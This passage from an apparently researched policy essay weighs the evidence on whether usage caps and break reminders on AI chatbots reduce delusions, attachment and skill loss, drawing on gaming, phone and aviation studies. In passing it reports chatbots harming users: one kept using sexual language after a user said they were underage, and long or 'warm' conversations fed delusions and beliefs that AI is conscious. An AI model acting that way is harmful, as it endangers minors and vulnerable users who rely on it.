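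Their conversation lengths also suggest that long sessions are only part of the problem. The 19 people had 4,761 conversations, half of them with 14 messages or fewer. The heaviest user exchanged more than 121,000 messages in 984 conversations over 19 months, and the longest conversation contained only about 1 percent of those messages.

Fourteen of the 19 people shared more than one conversation, and for 12 of those 14, the longest came in the first half of their history. One person's longest, at 5,067 messages, was among the first 2 percent of 323 conversations. If delusions simply deepened with total exposure, one might expect conversations to get longer over time. Perhaps a delusion sometimes takes hold in one very long conversation and then continues through many shorter ones, in which case a session limit would help most in the first weeks of use. However, length is a poor measure of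 delusion, and a person might also have moved to shorter conversations because very long ones had become slow or had reached the product's limit. Plotting the share of delusional messages against the number of earlier conversations would be a better test.

Kirk's trial is the clearest evidence that effects don't require long sessions. Its participants never talked for more than about ten minutes at a time, which is stricter than any ordinary session limit, but those with warm versions of the chatbot still ended the month more inclined to think that AI is conscious. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. Attachment developed even when the chatbot remembered nothing from previous days, so whatever carried over must have been in the person. Delusions may develop differently, since long conversations seem to play a larger part in them. To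 find out how much session length matters for ordinary beliefs, researchers could give two groups the same number of minutes per week, one in a single sitting and the other in short daily conversations, and question both again a month after they stop.

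## What happened when use was actually limited

The closest anyone has come to testing a usage cap on chatbots is Zhao's trial, which blocked use completely for two weeks rather than limiting it. The block left people slightly less lonely. Nobody seems to have given some people a daily allowance, let others use chatbots as much as they liked, and tested both groups' skills or beliefs months later. But studies of limits on video games and phone apps give some idea of what people do when they reach a limit.

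### Video games in China

In November 2019, China limited players under 18 to an hour and a half of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between ten at night and eight in the morning. Game companies had to enforce these limits by identifying which players were minors and cutting them off.

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) looked for an effect in the records of games built with Unity, a widely used set of game-making tools. The records cover 7.04 billion hours of play in mainland China, from 11 weeks before the rule to 11 weeks after it. The researchers classed an account's week as heavy if the account was played for more than four hours a day on six days.

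The share of accounts that played heavily in an average week rose from 0.77 percent before the rule to 0.88 percent after it, and average playtime rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. Zendle and colleagues don't think the rule caused the increase, because heavy play rose more in Belgium, Poland and Russia over the same weeks. They also found no fall in heavy play after September 2021, when China cut minors' gaming allowance to one hour on Friday, Saturday, Sunday and public holiday evenings.

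The main weakness is that the records don't include players' ages. Tencent, a large Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 percent of playtime on its games in September 2020, though their share may have been larger before the first rule. If their share was similar in Unity's records and every minor had halved their play, total playtime would have fallen by only about 3 percent. Such a fall could easily have gone unnoticed, because average playtime rose by 7 percent over the period. The definition of heavy play would also miss a 15-year-old's cut from three hours a day to an hour and a half.

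Zendle and colleagues still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. They suggest that minors may have avoided the limit by using accounts shared by adults, which would fit the slight fall in new installations after the rule. They also suggest that young players may have moved from large companies that enforced the rule to small ones that didn't. Unity's records come mostly from small developers, so they would show those players arriving but not leaving the big games. Total play could therefore have fallen without the study detecting it.

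From 2011 to 2021, South Korea instead barred under-16s from online games between midnight and early morning. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of survey answers suggesting that this curfew didn't reduce playtime either.

The Chinese study measured how long people played but didn't measure harm. Even a large fall in playtime might have done little for young people's wellbeing, since some of the large studies that Zendle and colleagues review found that total playtime hardly predicts wellbeing.

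### Limits that people set on their own phones

Limits work better when people want them. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment let some of them set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, but many people could postpone a limit with a snooze button.

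Separately, the economists offered some people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of six tempting apps over three weeks. The six were Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and the phone's web browser. The average person spent a total of 153 minutes a day on them.

| Outcome | Self-set limits | Payment for using the apps less |
|---|---|---|
| Six tempting apps | 22 minutes a day less (16%) | 56 minutes a day less (39%) |
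| Other apps on the phone | 12 minutes a day more | No clear change |
| The same six on other devices, by people's own estimate | 4 minutes a day more | 8 minutes a day less |
| Wellbeing, in standard deviations | 0.04 higher (could be chance) | 0.09 higher |

People spent about half of the time that the limits saved on other apps. Their total phone use therefore fell by roughly 10 minutes a day, or 3 percent of the earlier 333 minutes. If their estimates for other devices are right, the true reduction was nearer to 6 minutes.

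People also often overrode, or "snoozed," the limits they had chosen. Those limits would have cut 53 minutes a day across all apps if applied to people's earlier use. Allcott and colleagues attribute most of the gap between that figure and the actual reduction to snoozing.

The payments didn't push people towards other apps in the same way, and Allcott and colleagues don't settle on a reason. Perhaps people who reach a limit are already holding the phone and looking for something to do, while people paid to stay off it have made other plans.

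After the payments stopped, people still used the six apps for 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. That saved them about 11 hours over the six weeks, on top of the roughly 19 hours they had saved while the payments lasted. This is evidence against the objection that caps only delay harm, because if people had merely postponed their scrolling, their use should have risen above normal afterwards.

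Allcott and colleagues explain this as habit formation, in which using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. In their model, permanently removing people's self-control problems would cut use of the six apps by 48 minutes a day, about twice the immediate effect of the limits. If chatbot use is similarly habit-forming, a temporary cap could lower a person's total exposure by more than the use it directly prevents. But this applies to leisure use, since a translator who puts off 20 letters still has to translate them.

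Unlike the gaming study, this one measured more than hours of use, though it didn't test whether people became better at anything. The limits and the payments both lowered scores on phone addiction questionnaires, by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. Some of the questions ask whether people use their phones for longer than they intend, so the lower scores partly reflect the fall in use itself. The gain in wellbeing came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

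The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits. In the final weeks, 78 percent still had limits tight enough to restrict them. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have had less effect. The limits and payments also improved the survey results two to three times as much for people who had been most interested in cutting down. If a company imposed the same limits on everyone, many users would not want to keep to them.

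### Two hours a day on Character.AI

In late 2025, Character.AI capped teenagers' daily chatbot use for less than four weeks. According to Fortune, the company announced a two-hour limit on 29 October and planned to lower it over the following weeks, before ending open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. It also introduced a new age-checking system. No published study seems to have measured whether teenagers spent less time with chatbots overall, or whether they were better or worse off as a result.

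*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) mentions reports of teenagers using the service for as long as seven hours a day. The two-hour limit would have cut that by about 70 percent. But the paper describes the company's age restrictions as weakly enforced, because a child could sign up with a false age. If the new age checks missed such a child, the limit wouldn't have applied to her.

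*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines users' accounts of companion chatbots, including their reactions to age restrictions. Some users thought these restrictions removed something valuable. One argued that many teenagers use the apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments, and not mainly for sexual content. Another stopped using a platform because it asked for a face scan. Users also wanted time to adjust and alternatives.

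The same paper describes a chatbot that continued to use sexual language after the user said they were underage. A daily limit would do little to prevent this, because one such exchange can do harm in the first few minutes of use. As with other harms that a single exchange can cause, the remedy is to change what the chatbot can say.

### Reminders to take a break

Most of the newer measures are reminders, which a person can dismiss.

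| Measure | Whom it covers | What happens | Can the person continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's gaming rules | Players under 18 | Play stops at the limit | No |
| Character.AI's cap, late 2025 | Users under 18 | Chat stops after two hours a day | No |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Users of any age | A reminder after every two hours of continuous use | Yes |
| California's SB 243 | Users the company knows to be minors | A reminder at least every three hours | Yes |
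| ChatGPT's break reminders | Users in long sessions | A suggestion to take a break | Yes |

SB 243, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Neither the law nor the reminders OpenAI introduced in August 2025 set a maximum number of hours.

China's *Interim Measures* (2026), available in full in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, took effect on 15 July 2026 and go further in some respects. Article 18 requires providers to remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must also remind the user prominently that the replies come from an AI. Article 19 forbids providers from keeping a conversation going when a user asks to leave.

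The rules for children are stricter, but they don't set a fixed time limit. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services. Just Security, a law and policy website, describes a compulsory minors' mode "with time limits", but the rules only require the mode to offer time limits as a setting. This means a family that never turns the setting on has no cap.

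The rules also leave out most situations in which people might lose a skill. Article 2 exempts work assistants, educational tools and question-answering services that don't involve sustained emotional interaction. A student who copies proofs from a study assistant for five hours would get no reminder, and neither would a radiologist reading scans with AI.

No one seems to have evaluated the effects of these reminders yet, and the Chinese rules are less than three months old. Providers with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users have to carry out safety assessments that cover how long people use the service, so the data for an evaluation may already be accumulating. Researchers could compare users' total weekly time on the service before and after July if companies release the figures.

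Reminders seem likely to have small effects. Allcott's participants often overrode limits they had chosen themselves, so a pop-up that nobody asked for would probably achieve less. Reminders also depend on session length. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults who use chatbots, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length does. Someone who opens a chatbot 40 times a day for three minutes each time spends two hours with it and never sees a two-hour reminder. In Kirk's trial, beliefs shifted with sessions of ten minutes or less.

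### How exposure gets around a cap

A cap on one service lowers a person's total exposure only if they don't replace the lost use elsewhere. After China announced its new rules, several large providers restricted or shut down companions that users had created, although the rules didn't require this. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 89 posts about the change on the Chinese social network RedNote, along with about 3,400 comments and replies. Some users moved their companions to other services or rebuilt them, while others withdrew from the relationship. Moving often went badly because a saved chat history didn't necessarily restore shared memories or a familiar way of talking.

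People who post about losing a companion are probably among the most attached users, so these accounts can't show how common moving was. Yuan and colleagues chose their posts to understand people's experiences, not to estimate proportions. But the most attached users are also the people a cap is supposed to protect.

Many others might not look for a substitute at all. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use either a companion chatbot or word games every day for three weeks. In a survey four weeks later, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had continued after the study ended, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. The chatbot group hadn't sought out a companion themselves, which may explain why so few continued. A cap would hardly affect users like them, and most evasion would come from the people who reach the limit.

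A cap can fail to prevent harm if people move even part of their blocked use to another product. The worker in the earlier example regains 3 percent of her loss each week, and a cap that halves her 40 assisted tasks a week keeps her loss below the threshold. But if she moves 12 of every 22 blocked tasks to another product, the same proportion as the minutes Allcott's participants moved to other apps, she still does about 31 tasks a week with AI. Her loss then passes the threshold after a little over two years.

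The proportion could be higher for chatbots, because one company's assistant can usually do the same homework as another's, whereas a news app is a poor replacement for Facebook. Zhao's software avoided this problem by blocking many assistants at once, which a single company can't do.

A cap on each account also fails when people have several accounts or need none. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) reports how children experienced age checks during a ban on their social media accounts. One child who had given TikTok their real age said nothing had happened to their account. Others said they could still watch TikTok and YouTube without logging in. A chatbot that works without an account has the same problem because the company can't easily tell whether today's anonymous visitor reached the limit yesterday.

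People can also get more out of each permitted message. A student with 20 messages a day might start pasting in the whole worksheet instead of asking about one exercise at a time. He sends fewer messages, but the AI does at least as much of his work. Like a cap on messages, a cap on minutes doesn't measure how much thinking a person hands over, because a programmer can spend one minute giving an AI agent a task that would have taken her all afternoon.

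Finally, a person's own limit doesn't affect the AI-written text that other people send or publish. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses the delay to estimate the tool's effects. People who never used the tool could still read petitions written with its help. Reading such text is unlikely to make a person lose the ability to write. But if AI-written arguments shift beliefs, limiting a person's own chatbot use reduces only part of their exposure.

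The Change.org study also shows why dose is hard to measure. The researchers knew who had access to the tool but couldn't reliably tell who had used it, and anyone could have written a petition with a different AI. Their comparison works if outside AI use was similar in all four countries, which they assume. That assumption would fail in a trial of caps, because people who reach a limit have a reason to switch to another AI. Researchers running such a trial would have to record use on every product, as Allcott did with phones.

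### Requiring practice without AI

A school or hospital could require a certain amount of work without AI, which acts on recovery rather than exposure. It doesn't matter how many messages a trainee sends the rest of the week, or which product she uses, so long as she does the required work without AI. An employer can check that more easily than track her total AI use, for example by having her work in a room where the software is off.

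Aviation has the longest experience with limiting the use of automation. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The guidance set no required number of hours. American airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days, but they can do these in a simulator.

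The evidence that such practice preserves skill is suggestive at best. Haslbeck and Hoermann's comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots supports the idea, but those pilots had not been assigned different amounts of practice. The pilots Casner studied had more trouble keeping track of their position than controlling the aircraft, so a rule that counts landings could leave the more fragile skill unpractised.

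In medicine, the equivalent of a usage cap would be a quota of cases handled with the AI switched off. No published trial seems to have tested whether such a quota preserves doctors' skill. The Polish colonoscopy study and the simulation of 20 percent practice in *The enrichment paradox* both suggest that it may not do so fully, but neither is conclusive.

When doctors practice without AI, they can also harm patients, a risk that a cap on homework help doesn't carry. In an invented example, AI raises the share of patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma from 25 to 30 percent. If she does a fifth of her examinations without it, she finds adenomas in one fewer patient out of every hundred. That might be a reasonable tradeoff for a doctor who can still work when the software fails, but the harm falls on the patient whose growth she missed.

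Doctors could practice without AI on old cases, while their current patients still had the benefit of it. A radiologist could read 20 archived scans a week by herself and then check each reading against what the patient turned out to have, which she often can't do in ordinary work. Doctors could practice spotting growths on recorded colonoscopies in the same way. A trial could give one group of doctors this extra practice, cap another group's AI use at 80 percent of cases, and leave a third group alone. If the doctors with extra practice kept their skill while using AI for every patient, they wouldn't need a cap.

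It is less clear what the equivalent of practice would be for attachment or false beliefs. It might be time with other people, and some of Zhao's participants, who mostly used AI for practical tasks, turned to friends or colleagues instead. But a teenager who relies on a companion app to get through hard moments may have no one else to talk to. A limit would then take away the chatbot without giving her the contact that might help her recover.
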